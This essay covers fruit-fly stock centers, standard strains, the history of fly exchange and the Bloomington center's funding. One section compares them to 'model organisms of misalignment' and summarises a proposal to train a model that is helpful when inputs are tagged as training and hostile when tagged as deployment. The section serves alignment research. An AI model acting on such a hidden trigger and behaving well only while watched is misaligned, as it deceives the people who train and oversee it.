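# Stock centers, standard strains and naming rules in biology, and what AI misalignment research could take from them

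## What strains, stocks and model organisms are

Geneticists who study fruit flies, worms, mice and the bacterium *E. coli* work with populations that their field has bred for decades and shares between laboratories. To repeat a colleague's experiment, a researcher needs the same kind of organism, a way to confirm that it is the same, and a record of what others have found in it. To meet these needs, these communities have developed, over about a century, collections that keep and distribute living strains, standard strains that serve as a common point of comparison, rules for naming genes, and shared databases.

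The need for standard strains is clearest when two laboratories report different effects of the same mutation and nobody can tell whether the mutation's effects really differ or the laboratories just used different animals. Many such disagreements involve *white*, a mutation that Thomas Hunt Morgan described in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in 1910. It gives flies white eyes instead of the usual red. Because the change is so easy to see, laboratories use white-eyed flies as standard starting material for inserting other genes, often assuming that the mutation does little else. *More than meets the eye* (Rickle, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2025) points out that reports on how long these flies live conflict. In one comparison, white-eyed flies outlived a red-eyed strain called Oregon-R. In another, they lived no longer than a second red-eyed strain, Canton-S. Yet Oregon-R had outlived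 Canton-S, so the first result would suggest that white-eyed flies should outlive Canton-S too.

### Genes, alleles and backgrounds

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which cells make a particular product. Fly cells use the gene *white* to make a protein that moves the precursors of eye pigment, and various other small molecules, around inside cells. An allele is a version of a gene. Flies with the working allele, *w+*, have red eyes. The allele *w1118* lacks part of the gene's DNA, and without the protein no pigment forms. A fly's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is its observable traits, such as its eye color, how fast it climbs and how long it lives.

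Much of fly genetics involves inferring genotype from phenotype. *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers anesthetize flies with carbon dioxide and sort them under a microscope by eye color, wing shape and bristle length. White eyes suggest a broken *white* gene, but they give no information about the thousands of other genes in the fly, which make up its genetic background.

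A strain is a population of shared descent that people keep and breed as one genetically defined kind. Fly geneticists also say "stock" or "line", and the historian Bangham (2019), in *Living collections*, treats the three words as synonyms. Every strain combines the allele of interest with a background, and the background matters: how strongly a mutation shows depends on it, and on the conditions in which the animals grow up, as Chandler, Chari and colleagues (2017) stress in *How well do you know your mutation?*

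The species *Drosophila melanogaster* as a whole is a model organism. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* gives a definition from the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who describe model organisms as non-human species that are easy to breed in large numbers in the laboratory and that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread with the genome-sequencing projects of the 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms in 2000. The entry also distinguishes a minimal sense, in which an organism need only stand in for some feature of another, from fuller senses that require standardized animals and shared resources to support their use.

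### Separating the mutation from the strain

To find out what *white* does by itself, Rickle and colleagues crossed a working allele from a red-eyed strain called Harwich into a *w1118* strain. In each generation of this procedure, called backcrossing, they mated red-eyed daughters, which had to carry the working allele, with white-eyed *w1118* males. Each cross halves the donor strain's average share of the genome, so after ten crosses about one part in a thousand remains, plus a stretch of chromosome around *white* that tends to be inherited with it. The tenth cross produced red-eyed and white-eyed siblings with nearly the same genetic background.

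Eye color made no difference to lifespan among these siblings, and the team attributed the earlier conflicting results to genetic background. Eye color also did not affect how far apart the flies settled, although an earlier study had reported that it did. Other effects persisted. White-eyed flies slept less and climbed worse, though their climbing did not decline faster with age. White-eyed males stored less fat, and white-eyed females died sooner when starved. The paper acknowledges that its design was limited to one donor allele and one recipient strain, and that it included no rescue experiment, in which researchers restore the gene and see whether the normal trait returns. The effects might differ in another background.

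Without this kind of control, even a large sample cannot show that a mutation alone causes a difference between strains. Fidan (2026), in *Line-dependent differences in locomotor performance*, filmed 2,000 flies from five strains as they climbed glass tubes. Over the longer distance, Oregon-R averaged 0.93 centimeters per second and the *w1118* strain 0.59, and the five strains ranked in the same order in all 5,000 statistical resamplings. The strains clearly differ, but nobody had backcrossed the mutants to a common genetic background, and Fidan states that the difference cannot be attributed to the mutations alone. The matched siblings also differed in climbing, so *white* probably accounts for some of the gap, though how much is unknown.

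Backcrossing does not always settle the argument. An early report said that mutations in another fly gene, *Indy*, nearly doubled lifespan. *No Influence of Indy on Lifespan in Drosophila* (Toivonen, Walker and colleagues, 2007) tested the two most-studied of these mutations in several backgrounds and found no effect after correcting for background. The group that had first described the mutations then reported, in *Indy Mutations and Drosophila Longevity*, that one of them lengthened life in three further backgrounds. A later review, *INDY*, cites longer life even after ten generations of backcrossing. Both groups accept that background matters, but they still disagree about whether *Indy* affects lifespan. *The Conditional Nature of Genetic Interactions* notes similar disputes over stress tolerance and pigmentation.

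### What a comparable experiment needs

Two experiments are comparable when they use the same specimen, the same name for it, and the same record of what is known about it, and any one of these can differ even when the other two match.

Populations of the fruit fly strain Canton-S have diverged while keeping the same name. For *Sub-strains of Drosophila Canton-S differ markedly in their locomotor behavior* (2015), Colomb, Brembs and colleagues gathered five Canton-S populations and kept them under the same conditions for years. They then recorded single flies walking on a platform between two black stripes. On twelve measures of walking, the five populations fell into three groups. Flies in some populations headed almost straight for the stripes, with a typical deviation of about 10 degrees. In others the deviation was about 30 degrees, compared with 44 for a random walk. Even two populations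 that a Paris laboratory had split only in 2007 behaved quite differently. The team thinks the most likely cause is that a new stock starts from a few flies whose genes are not typical of the parent population. As an example of how such differences can affect findings, they describe two studies that disagreed on whether a mutant called *crammer* had a memory deficit. The mutants scored the same in both studies, but the "Canton-S" flies used as controls scored differently.

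People often use one label for both a strain and an allele, which is a version of a gene. Rickle and colleagues identify their white-eyed flies by a stock number, 3605, at the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center in Indiana, the largest fly collection in the world. Fidan took flies from a private laboratory collection and gives the number for the *w1118* allele in FlyBase, the fly community's database. Many populations carry that allele, so its number doesn't identify a particular population as the stock number does. The two papers' flies share the allele but perhaps not much of their genetic background.

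A researcher who has the right flies under the right name can still draw the wrong conclusion if she lacks their records. Suppose she compares white-eyed flies that carry a second mutation with red-eyed controls. If she does not know that the loss of *white* impairs climbing, she will blame the second mutation for the white-eyed flies' poor climbing. Most mutant flies look much alike, and Bangham describes a stock as useless unless its label is correct and researchers can look up its genotype, origin and use in past experiments.

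Specimen, name and record are usable only if two further conditions are met. The first is proof of identity, since a label can be wrong and looking at the fly will seldom reveal the error. A red-eyed female with one working copy of *white* looks the same as a female with two. To be sure that all their females had two, Rickle and colleagues mated red-eyed flies in single pairs, kept only the vials in which every offspring had red eyes, and continued to check for white-eyed ones. For stocks with more complicated genetics, staff at Bloomington may need several weeks of test crosses to determine what a single vial contains.

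The other condition is that someone must be willing to send the flies, on terms that let the recipient experiment with them. Ankeny and Leonelli, whose list the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, count free or well-regulated exchange of materials among the features of successful model-organism communities, along with stock centers, databases and long-term public funding. The matched *white* lines are available on request from the paper's corresponding author. This arrangement is common, but it depends on that author continuing to keep the flies.

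Keeping a strain the same takes continual work because its organisms reproduce, mutate and die. By contrast, two bottles of the same salt from different suppliers are interchangeable once an assay has shown that both are pure, and they stay pure on the shelf. Flies moved to fresh food every two weeks go through about 26 generations a year, and Rickle and colleagues estimate that Morgan's original *white* mutant has been through nearly 3,000 generations in laboratories. Mutations arise along the way, and in a small population some spread by chance until every fly carries them, a process geneticists call genetic drift. A neglected vial dries out within two or three months, and Bangham wrote in 2019 that nobody could yet reliably store flies by freezing their embryos.

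A strain is also easier to replace than a museum specimen. A museum that loses the beetle from which a naturalist first described a species cannot replace it, but a stock center that loses a vial can often replace it with flies from another collection. Researchers can in principle also rebuild a strain that they engineered. Fly collections can therefore discard stocks that have fallen out of use, whereas every loss harms collections of seeds, tissues and blood, which exist to preserve diversity. The replacement flies are descendants or relatives of the lost ones, though, and the two Paris populations show how quickly related flies can diverge.

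### Misaligned AI models as model organisms

Some AI researchers now use the term "model organism" for certain AI models. The model behind a chat assistant consists largely of learned numbers, called weights, stored in a file that a computer can copy exactly. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behavior. The model it starts from is the base model, even if its developer has already tuned it for chat. Fine-tuning can rewrite the whole file, or researchers can train a small set of weight changes and store them separately as an adapter, a much smaller file that turns the base model into the modified one.

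A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a harmful or deceptive tendency so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from a team at the AI company Anthropic, sketches how to make one. The researchers give the model a standing instruction to tell users that it hates them, and they tag every input as either training or deployment. They then train the model to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, with all inputs tagged as training, and let it reason in a private scratchpad that doesn't affect its score. Afterwards they switch the tag to deployment and check whether the model becomes hostile. If it does, they have a model that behaved well only during training.

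That knowledge was the main scientific reason for the proposal. According to the proposal, there was almost no strong evidence for or against the most worrying failures, in which a model deceives the people who train it. Ordinary testing could not supply much, since a model that deceives well passes the test. Models with a known defect would let researchers study what causes deception and check whether a given method detects or removes it. The proposal describes such models as "in vitro" demonstrations and does not otherwise explain its choice of the biological term, but they closely resemble mutant strains, in that the experimenter starts from a known defect and studies its causes and effects. Just as a mutation sits in a strain's genetic background, each defect would sit in a base model with its own training history, because the team planned only to fine-tune existing models.

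The proposal also included an objection to its own plan that biologists would recognize. A defect that researchers put in on purpose may work differently from one that arises unprompted, so a remedy that cures the first may fail on the second. The proposed answer was to build many such models by different methods and trust the conclusions that held across them. That requires comparing models, often from different laboratories, and researchers then face the fly geneticist's problem of knowing whether two results differ because of the defect or because of something else in the model. The need for comparison is also in tension with another part of the proposal, which treated the danger as limited so long as nobody released the models publicly.

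Misaligned models already qualify as model organisms in the minimal sense, because they stand in for something else. The fuller senses depend on standardization and shared resources, so the question is which of the biologists' institutions carry over to misaligned models and who could run them. Model weights do not mutate or die, so they may not need the arrangements biologists use to counter genetic drift and death. But weights can still be mislabeled, their records can be lost, and permission to use them can be withheld.

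## How early fly geneticists shared stocks without a center

For two decades from about 1913, a geneticist who wanted a particular strain of fruit fly wrote to someone who had it. Often that was Calvin Bridges, who looked after the flies of Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University. According to Kaufman's *Brief History*, an account of the Bloomington stock center and its origins, Bridges gave free samples to anyone who asked, sometimes before the group had published anything about the flies.

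In *Lords of the Fly*, a 1994 book on the early fly laboratories, the historian Robert Kohler calls the customs behind this a moral economy, meaning unwritten rules about who owes what to whom. He took the phrase from E. P. Thompson, a historian of food riots in eighteenth-century England. Thompson's rioters acted on old, seldom spoken rules about what the owners of food owed to consumers in a shortage. In *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, a shorter restatement of the book, Kohler (1999) argues that research groups have similar rules about who may use the tools, who gets the credit and who decides what to study.

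### The rules of exchange

Morgan's group shared its flies, and its members discouraged one another from claiming a strain or a line of research as their own. Credit for an idea went to the person who first made it work in an experiment, whoever had suggested it. The group talked about flies all day, so nobody could have said for certain where an idea had come from. The rule suited steady workers such as Bridges and Alfred Sturtevant. Hermann Muller, a student who thought quickly but spent years preparing his experiments, came to believe that Morgan had invented the rule to deny him the credit he deserved.

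Kohler reconstructs the rules for exchanging flies between laboratories from the letters that accompanied the tubes. Anyone who received flies had to send flies in return if asked. Donors generally did not accept money instead, except for classroom stocks, since teachers had nothing to send back. Recipients also had to tell the donor which experiments they planned, especially if the two were working on similar problems. The donor could then point out an overlap early, and a recipient who went ahead anyway could not claim to be unaware of it.

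The third rule limited ownership. A researcher could claim a problem for a while, but strains belonged to the whole community. Borrowers had to ask the maker's permission to use elaborately constructed stocks, such as those Bridges had built for mapping genes, but everyone assumed the maker would agree. The Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier once failed to ask because he didn't know the etiquette, and others wondered whether they could trust him with more flies. When Curt Stern asked Morgan's group to leave him a problem that both had started on, Sturtevant replied that nobody had a copyright on a problem and that the group was doing the work well, and Stern let the matter drop. Kohler knows of no serious abuse of the system, and no case of anyone carrying out the implied threat to stop sending flies.

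### Why sharing paid

The group's main project, begun in 1912, was to map the positions of genes on chromosomes. The researchers crossed flies that carried two mutations on the same chromosome and counted how often the offspring inherited one without the other. Paired chromosomes exchange segments when a female makes eggs, and the exchange separates distant genes more often than close ones. If the exchange separates two genes in 50 of 1,000 offspring, the estimated distance is 5 percent, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. At the same rate in 10,000 offspring, the error falls to about 0.2. Precise maps therefore needed very large numbers of flies. Visible mutations appear in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, but the experiments were large enough to keep turning up new mutants, and each of those had to be mapped too. Kohler compares the process to a breeder reactor,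 which makes more fuel than it burns.

By 1912 Morgan had more mutants than his group could study. He sent some, with instructions, to biology teachers at small colleges, who did part of the work in return for a doctorate. Colleagues who asked for a mutant were usually taking on work the group had no time for. Morgan wrote in a 1917 letter, quoted by Rubin (2015) in *FlyBook*, that the group supplied even unpublished material and that he had never liked "locking up your stuff". He admitted that this might be no special virtue, because flies were "like the air we breathe".

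Sharing also helped the group persuade the many biologists who at first distrusted gene maps. Those biologists could have dismissed a method that worked only at Columbia, but laboratories that received the flies could make it work themselves. Students could join the field knowing that they would still have flies after they left. And because recipients disclosed their plans, the leading laboratories learned who was working on what well before publication. Bangham says that powerful geneticists promoted the exchange to get this early knowledge and to divide the labor of mapping.

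Kohler attributes the sharing mainly to the abundance of flies, though he adds that American biologists of the time already valued mutual aid. Maize geneticists pooled information about their stocks for nearly the opposite reason: the stocks were slow to make. In January 1934 they were sent a letter from Cornell University (1934) that listed existing stocks and explained that building the right one for an experiment could take several years. Abundance made generosity easier for the fly group, but a community could evidently organize sharing without it.

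### The newsletter and its price

Letters between friends worked less well as the field spread. In March 1934 Bridges and Milislav Demerec, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, brought out the first issue of a newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*. Its preface, which is still quoted on the newsletter's website, credited a good part of the field's achievements to the policy of free exchange. The newsletter usually contained technical tips, short research notes, a directory of laboratories and their staff, and lists of each laboratory's stocks (Dietrich and Tambasco 2007, *Beyond the Boss and the Boys*). Morgan's group had taken its collection to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1928, and in 1934 the newsletter printed the first Caltech list, of 572 stocks. That collection later moved to Indiana and became the core of the Bloomington center.

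According to Bangham, a laboratory could get the newsletter only if it let the editors publish its own stock list. If the editors had sent it to everyone, many laboratories would probably have read the other lists and published nothing, since that was easiest. Suppose a small laboratory has forty mutants and needs another. It can look up the strain in the newsletter and write once, instead of writing to one colleague after another until it finds the right flies. In return, other laboratories can see its forty mutants and ask for them, and it would be awkward to refuse a colleague whose flies it may want next year. Each added list also makes the next issue more useful, which gives the remaining laboratories more reason to join.

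Kaufman, who moved the Caltech collection to Indiana, describes a philosophy of freely sharing everything and says the newsletter was all about that (Seletz 2019, *Earliest records of fruit fly genetics research donated to Indiana University*). Fly geneticists did hold this philosophy, but the newsletter's editors did not rely on it alone.

The condition also did not guarantee a complete list, because reciprocity could discourage disclosure as well as encourage it. The notes in the second issue open with *Nomenclature* by Bridges and Muller (1934). Further on, Muller admits that he left many stocks with chromosome abnormalities off his own list because other laboratories generally were not listing theirs.

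Muller also objected to a notice on the newsletter's cover, which told readers not to use its contents in publications without the author's specific permission. He thought this made no sense for a newsletter meant to help people do research. If readers needed permission even to mention a result and acknowledge its source, he argued, they would need it all the more to use a result without mentioning it, and every reader would have to write to every contributor each time. He proposed that anyone could use the material as long as they acknowledged it, and would need consent only to leave the acknowledgment out. Although Muller was a founding member of the group whose unwritten rules Kohler admires, he had concluded that unwritten rules were not enough for a newsletter. He wrote that even scientists had to settle such terms openly beforehand if they were to cooperate.

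At a conference on genetic stocks in the early 1940s, delegates judged that the fly and maize communities had the best arrangements and credited their newsletters. Researchers on mice, rats, rabbits and chickens had no newsletters and relied on individual laboratories, breeders and drug companies. But fly and maize researchers were also the ones with strong traditions of cooperation, so their newsletters may have been a result of good exchange as well as a cause of it.

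The period without a center was also ending. In the newsletter's second issue, *Drosophila stock center at Cold Spring Harbor* (Demerec, 1934) announced a collection that would supply the eastern United States and Europe, with support from the Carnegie Institution of Washington and the Rockefeller Foundation. It would also keep duplicates of valuable Caltech stocks in case one laboratory lost them. A stock given by one laboratory to another is a backup only if the recipient keeps it alive.

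### Drososhare, an exchange without the condition

In August 2017 a group in Berlin launched Drososhare, a website it described as a distributed stock center. The site kept no flies. Laboratories would send in their stock lists, and Drososhare would correct the names and symbols for two dollars a stock. A laboratory that sent flies to another would earn credits, called drosocoins, to spend on requests for flies.

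Drososhare had closed by November 2018. Bangham reports that it struggled to recruit participants and that people at conventional stock centers doubted it could standardize the lists well enough. Some also feared that laboratories would share copies of strains the centers maintained, which would reduce the centers' income. SciCrunch's *Drososhare*, an entry in a registry of research resources, lists no papers that mention the service, though researchers who found flies through it may not have named it in their papers.

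Bangham attributes this to Drososhare's lack of leverage. The newsletter's editors could withhold something that laboratories wanted, but Drososhare had no additional resource to withhold from those who did not share. Its credits could not make up for this at the start, because a drosocoin is worth only as much as the flies that other members offer.

The two cases differ in more than the membership rule, so the comparison is only suggestive. A laboratory that stayed out of the newsletter in 1934 had few other ways to learn who held which flies. By 2017, a laboratory could search the database FlyBase and order from Bloomington, which by Kaufman's figures held 67,634 stocks at the end of that year. Drososhare could have copied the newsletter's membership rule and still failed, because a laboratory would have lost very little by refusing to join.

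### Who gained most

Free exchange helped small laboratories, but it also strengthened those that were already strong. Bridges and other large suppliers sent out far more flies than they received, so they heard about the most research plans. The mapping stocks of Bridges's group became standard, as did its way of doing genetics. Giving credit for finished work favored those with the people and flies to finish it, so Sturtevant's answer to Stern was less even-handed than it sounds. Bangham calls the moral economy of fly exchange "tightly controlled".

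Kohler found that nobody was actually cut off, and the group sent its best material even to potential competitors. This is some evidence that fear of exclusion didn't drive the sharing, though people may obey a threat that nobody ever carries out. Kohler also notes that no group of comparable size and talent challenged Morgan's for almost twenty-five years, and that the lack of rivals encouraged free exchange. For most of that period, the system depended on the generosity of one dominant group, so its early success is weaker evidence of how equals would have behaved.

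Recipients got the flies for free, but someone had to pay for the work of keeping and sending them. Bridges spent much of his time packing and sending stocks. The Carnegie Institution employed him and Sturtevant from 1914, and its grant kept the group together for thirty years. Other laboratories relied on assistants. Dietrich and Tambasco count 15 women and 51 men in American fly laboratories in the newsletter's 1934 directory. They class 11 of the women and 5 of the men as technical assistants, a category that includes stock keepers.

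### When gifts are enough

Gift exchange works when a donor can give a strain away and still have it, when there are more good problems than people to work on them, and when researchers deal with one another often enough to care about their reputations. Somebody also has to pay for keeping and sending the strains. A large community can still meet the first condition, but the others become harder to meet as the community grows.

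Dietrich and Tambasco counted 66 people in American fly laboratories in 1934 and 602 in 1970, excluding a few whose sex they could not determine. The Drosophila Information Service (1966) printed 1,100 copies of its January issue. For some laboratories, its index of stock lists referred readers to lists printed six or seven issues earlier. A geneticist in a field that large cannot know everyone's habits, and an old list may include stocks that died out years ago.

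Competition can undermine exchange even in a small field. The fly geneticist George Beadle found this when he moved into vitamin research, where only the first laboratory to identify a substance got the reward and rivals kept secrets. Kohler also links the decline of open exchange among molecular biologists to biotechnology money, which brought patents and formal contracts.

The cost of upkeep also grew. From the 1970s, researchers searching for interesting mutations produced thousands of lines at a time, more than most laboratories could keep alive, let alone post to colleagues on request. Voluntary payments did not sustain the stock centers that took over this work. The European center at Umeå in Sweden asked national research councils for voluntary subscriptions, could not make the reluctant ones pay, and closed in 2000 for lack of money. The Bloomington center also began with voluntary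 fees but had to make them compulsory.

Many laboratories still send flies to one another without charge. The University of Cambridge's fly facility, for example, passes outside requests for hard-to-find stocks to local researchers (Cambridge Fly Facility, *Our Drosophila Stock List*). But by default it does not disclose which stocks a laboratory keeps there (Cambridge Fly Facility, *Stock-Keeping Service*). In 1934 a laboratory had to publish which stocks it kept before it could receive the newsletter.

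## What a stock center does: the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center

A stock center collects strains of organisms, keeps them alive, documents and checks them, and sends them to researchers on request. The largest one for fruit flies is the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University. It holds about 93,000 strains, and more than 7,800 researchers at nearly 2,000 institutions use it, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University*.

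### Laboratories, suppliers, libraries and archives

Many fly laboratories also keep hundreds or thousands of stocks and send them to colleagues, so Bangham finds no sharp line between a large laboratory collection and a stock center. They differ mainly in their obligations to outsiders. A laboratory keeps flies for its own research and can stop at any time. In 2022 the Janelia Research Campus, a private research institute near Washington, decided to discard 10,000 of its stocks. It gave outside users until November 15 to order these stocks and asked them to use the public centers for any stock available there (*Fly Stock Reduction*, 2022).

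A public center cannot choose its users in this way. In *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA*, McCluskey, Boundy-Mills and colleagues (2017) explain that US federal support obliges a collection to share its material regardless of personal preference, past relationships or affiliation. For many years, yeast geneticists had no central collection of this kind. They mostly got strains from one another, and the owners could limit who received them.

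Commercial suppliers stock only flies that sell well. Flinn Scientific, a school supplier, lists ten kinds, most of them at $10, and ships them only to schools, museums and science centers. The list includes white-eyed flies, but a researcher who needs flies missing a particular stretch of a chromosome will not find them there.

A stock center also differs from an archive. In 1993 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the main American fly collections, brought together curators of living collections from across biology. Kathleen Matthews, who managed the Bloomington collection, co-wrote the meeting report, which compared genetic stock centers to libraries, and collections of seeds or tissues to archives. An archive is meant to be permanent and complete, because nobody knows which specimen a future biologist will need, while a library holds working copies for present readers,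 and its staff add and discard titles as demand changes.

A collection can be partly a library and partly an archive. The Fungal Genetics Stock Center classes a strain as archival once nobody has ordered it for ten years, and then supplies it as-is. McCluskey and colleagues note that some wild fly species survive only in a stock center, because biologists can no longer collect them in nature.

### From Pasadena to Bloomington

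The collection that Calvin Bridges kept for Morgan's group moved to Caltech in 1928. Edward Lewis, a student of Alfred Sturtevant, ran it from 1948 until he retired. The NSF paid for its upkeep from 1958. By the early 1980s Lewis was about to retire, and Caltech's administrators did not want to keep housing the flies.

Kaufman heard this from a colleague while waiting in line for lunch at a fly conference in California. He offered to take the collection to Indiana, which had good fly facilities and lower costs. He also had a manager in mind, Matthews, then a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory who knew flies, was well organized and did not want a teaching post. In 1986 the collection, by then 1,675 stocks, moved to Bloomington. Nobody had planned for Lewis's succession, and the old, heavily used collection was rehoused largely because of a chance conversation.

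Matthews and the center's staff added yearly figures to Kaufman's account, which show how the collection and its use have grown since. A subculture is a fresh vial started from a stock and sent to a user. The last column is the number of subcultures sent divided by the number of stocks held.

| Year | Stocks held | Subcultures sent | Sent per stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2,600 | 3,350 | 1.3 |
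| 1995 | 4,800 | 25,500 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7,880 | 85,650 | 10.9 |
| 2005 | 20,570 | 158,400 | 7.7 |
| 2010 | 30,810 | 196,930 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 58,874 | 243,148 | 4.1 |
| 2019 | 76,191 | 204,672 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 87,912 | 171,706 | 2.0 |

Much of the growth came from a few large gifts. According to The Scientist's *Exelixis releases fruit fly stocks*, the biotechnology company Exelixis released nearly 18,000 strains to academic researchers and divided them between Bloomington and Harvard Medical School. According to Fly Research Portal's *BDSC offering the split-Gal4 collection donated by the HHMI Janelia Research Campus* (2017), Janelia donated more than 7,000 lines for switching on genes in chosen cells. That 2017 gift accounts for most of the year's increase of about 8,500 stocks. Funders usually pay for a large-scale search for mutants only if other researchers can get the resulting lines,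 so such a project depends on a stock center agreeing to take them.

Shipments peaked in 2015 and had fallen by nearly a third by 2023, while the collection grew by half. The center now has fewer orders per stock, on average, to justify keeping each one.

### Keeping the flies alive

Bloomington keeps its flies at 22°C, where a generation takes about two weeks. At 25°C, the usual laboratory temperature, a generation takes ten days, which fits a working week less well. Every two weeks a stock keeper tips the flies from each vial onto fresh food and discards the old vial, which is then steam-sterilized.

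The center keeps each stock in at least two vials and maintains a backup copy of the whole collection. In March 2019 it moved the backup from the basement of the same building to a site across campus, as a precaution against disaster. Bangham, writing that year, counted about 300,000 living cultures, roughly four for every stock. About 55 stock keepers, most of them women working part-time, looked after them. Their hours added up to 22 full-time posts, or more than 13,000 cultures per post.

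Janelia has robots for transferring flies, but staff at Bloomington argue that a trained person has to check the flies' health at every transfer, since some mutants barely breed even in a vial. The center's most experienced keepers look after the weakest strains. The transfers cannot stop. When Indiana shut down in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the center halted shipments for two months, but its stock keepers spread out into empty classrooms and kept transferring flies.

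Freezing would remove most of this labor. It would also halt genetic drift, because frozen embryos do not breed. *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* (Bilder and Irvine, 2017) reports that the Bloomington center and its counterparts still had no reliable method in 2017. The hard part is getting protective chemicals into the embryo before freezing it. A Harvard laboratory has now improved this step by treating embryos with fenchone instead of the usual limonene. *A Cool Discovery* (2026), a notice from Harvard's department of organismic and evolutionary biology, reports that more than 10 percent of the treated embryos grew into adults, compared with 0.5 to 2 percent before. The laboratory also revived valuable strains after 12 months in liquid nitrogen.

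This is a large improvement, but it has not made freezing routine. The paper *Permeabilization with fenchone enhances cryopreservation of Drosophila embryos* says only that further refinement "may enable" freezing to replace continuous culture. NIH is still funding a project, due to run until December 2026, to make the technique work at the scale of a stock center (University of Minnesota's *Resources for Drosophila embryo cryopreservation at lab and stock center scale*). Low survival could also change a stock genetically, because the revived stock would descend from only the few embryos that survived thawing. A small number of founders was the most likely reason that the Canton-S populations diverged.

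### Checking a disputed stock

Three or four of Bloomington's staff investigate when a customer suspects that the flies do not match their label. They have doctoral or postdoctoral training, and their colleagues call them "the scientists". Most mutants look alike, so the scientists often have to breed the flies to identify them.

In an attached-X stock, the female's two X chromosomes are joined together. She cannot give a single X to each son, as mothers normally do, so her sons get their X from their father. Geneticists order the stock for this property, but now and then the joined chromosomes separate and the property is lost. To test a doubtful vial, a scientist could mate its red-eyed females with white-eyed males. If the chromosomes are still joined, the sons will have white eyes like their fathers. Red-eyed sons would show that the chromosomes have separated.

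Other stocks need several crosses in a row, and each cross takes a full generation, so one diagnosis can take weeks. If the stock has broken down, the managers replace it from the backup or try to rebuild it from other strains. Occasionally they can do neither, and the stock is lost. The backup helps only if the fault arose after the two copies were separated, so it can't fix a stock that arrived with the wrong label.

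### What comes in and what goes out

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center accepts strains that many laboratories are likely to want, such as general-purpose genetic tools and well-studied mutations. Its accession policy excludes strains that would interest only one or two laboratories, strains whose future value is purely speculative, and strains of mainly historical interest. The flies must be reasonably healthy and stay the same without anyone selecting the right ones in each generation. With rare exceptions, the donor must also let the center send them to any researcher for any purpose. Bilder and Irvine report that 98 donors gave 2,600 stocks in 2016.

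When the center adds a strain to its collection, the managers decide how it will appear in the catalogue and may change its name to fit the community's rules. Before a large set arrives, they often discuss names with the donor and with curators at the database FlyBase. Bloomington itself asks that the symbols be short enough to write on a vial.

The center also removes stocks. It removes a stock if a critical part of it turns out to differ from its description. It may also remove one if another stock now does the same job better, or if the collection holds several alleles with much the same effect. About once a year the managers publish a list of candidates on a web page called "Pruning". In 2017, users had from June 15 to July 31 to order any of 1,584 stocks, a little under 3 percent of the collection, before the center destroyed them (Parks 2017, *Cull News*). Users can object to a removal,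 or order the flies and maintain them themselves.

The managers judge a stock's usefulness by looking at how many papers it has led to and by asking donors and users. Some donors resist discarding a stock, especially when they have spent years and a great deal of money making the flies. Kevin Cook, who managed the center with Matthews, told Bangham that getting rid of stocks could be slow and difficult.

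Past use is an imperfect guide to future use. McCluskey and colleagues argue that old material can answer questions nobody had thought of when a collection acquired it. Their best example is the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, which became practical with an enzyme from a heat-loving bacterium that had been in a public collection for almost twenty years. A curator who decided what to keep by the number of orders might have thrown that bacterium out. But a frozen bacterium costs little to keep, while every fly stock needs new food every two weeks. As long as flies have to be kept this way, a center that never discarded any stocks would eventually run out of room for new ones.

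### Who pays

Until the mid-1990s, Bloomington's flies were free to users, and the NSF paid for them. NSF officials had begun to question this because much of the research that used the flies had grants from the far richer NIH, so the NSF was in effect subsidizing another agency's projects. DeLill Nasser, an NSF program director, worked out what each agency was contributing and persuaded NIH to share the cost. The two agencies then required the center to recover some of its expenses from users, and it introduced fees in 1995, although some fly researchers had strongly resisted the idea.

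The center made fees compulsory in the late 1990s because voluntary payments brought in too little. This did not deter users, at least at first, and shipments more than tripled between 1995 and 2000. Users were covering 75 percent of the center's costs by 2017, according to Bilder and Irvine, and now cover about 80 percent. The NIH grant mainly supports the core management team, and fees finance most of the daily operation (NIH RePORTER's *Resource Component*, an entry in the agency's grants database).

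On the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's 2025 price list, the first five stocks in a calendar year cost $28.80 each and the next 95 cost $17.80 each, so a laboratory's first order of the year costs $411 if it is for 20 stocks. Handling adds $6.30 within the United States, and postage starts at $5.10. The same 20 stocks cost $190, less than half as much, at the prices in the center's *Stock, Handling & Postage Fees for 2017*. The Vienna Drosophila Resource Center still charges far more than Bloomington, with an order of 20 costing €1,134 according to its *Resource/Service Fees*.

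The total cost is less certain. NIH awarded the center $762,138 in the 2024 fiscal year. If that was all NIH contributed and it covered a fifth of the costs, the center spends about $3.8 million a year, or a little over $40 per stock.

Bloomington's managers told Bangham that a stock paid for itself at about six orders a year, and that heavily used stocks made up for the rest. The figure of six can only be a rule of thumb. In 2018 the center sent out about three subcultures per stock. If each counted as an order and every stock needed six, fees would have covered about half of the costs, but they covered three quarters. Either way, most stocks lose money and a popular minority supports them. The managers warned that with too many unprofitable stocks "the system will collapse". Orders per stock have fallen since 2018, so the center has to discard more stocks, charge more or find more grant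 money, and it has certainly charged more.

### Three centers in trouble

During the 1990s three other fly centers ran into serious difficulty. Bangham's account of them suggests that a center needs more than healthy flies.

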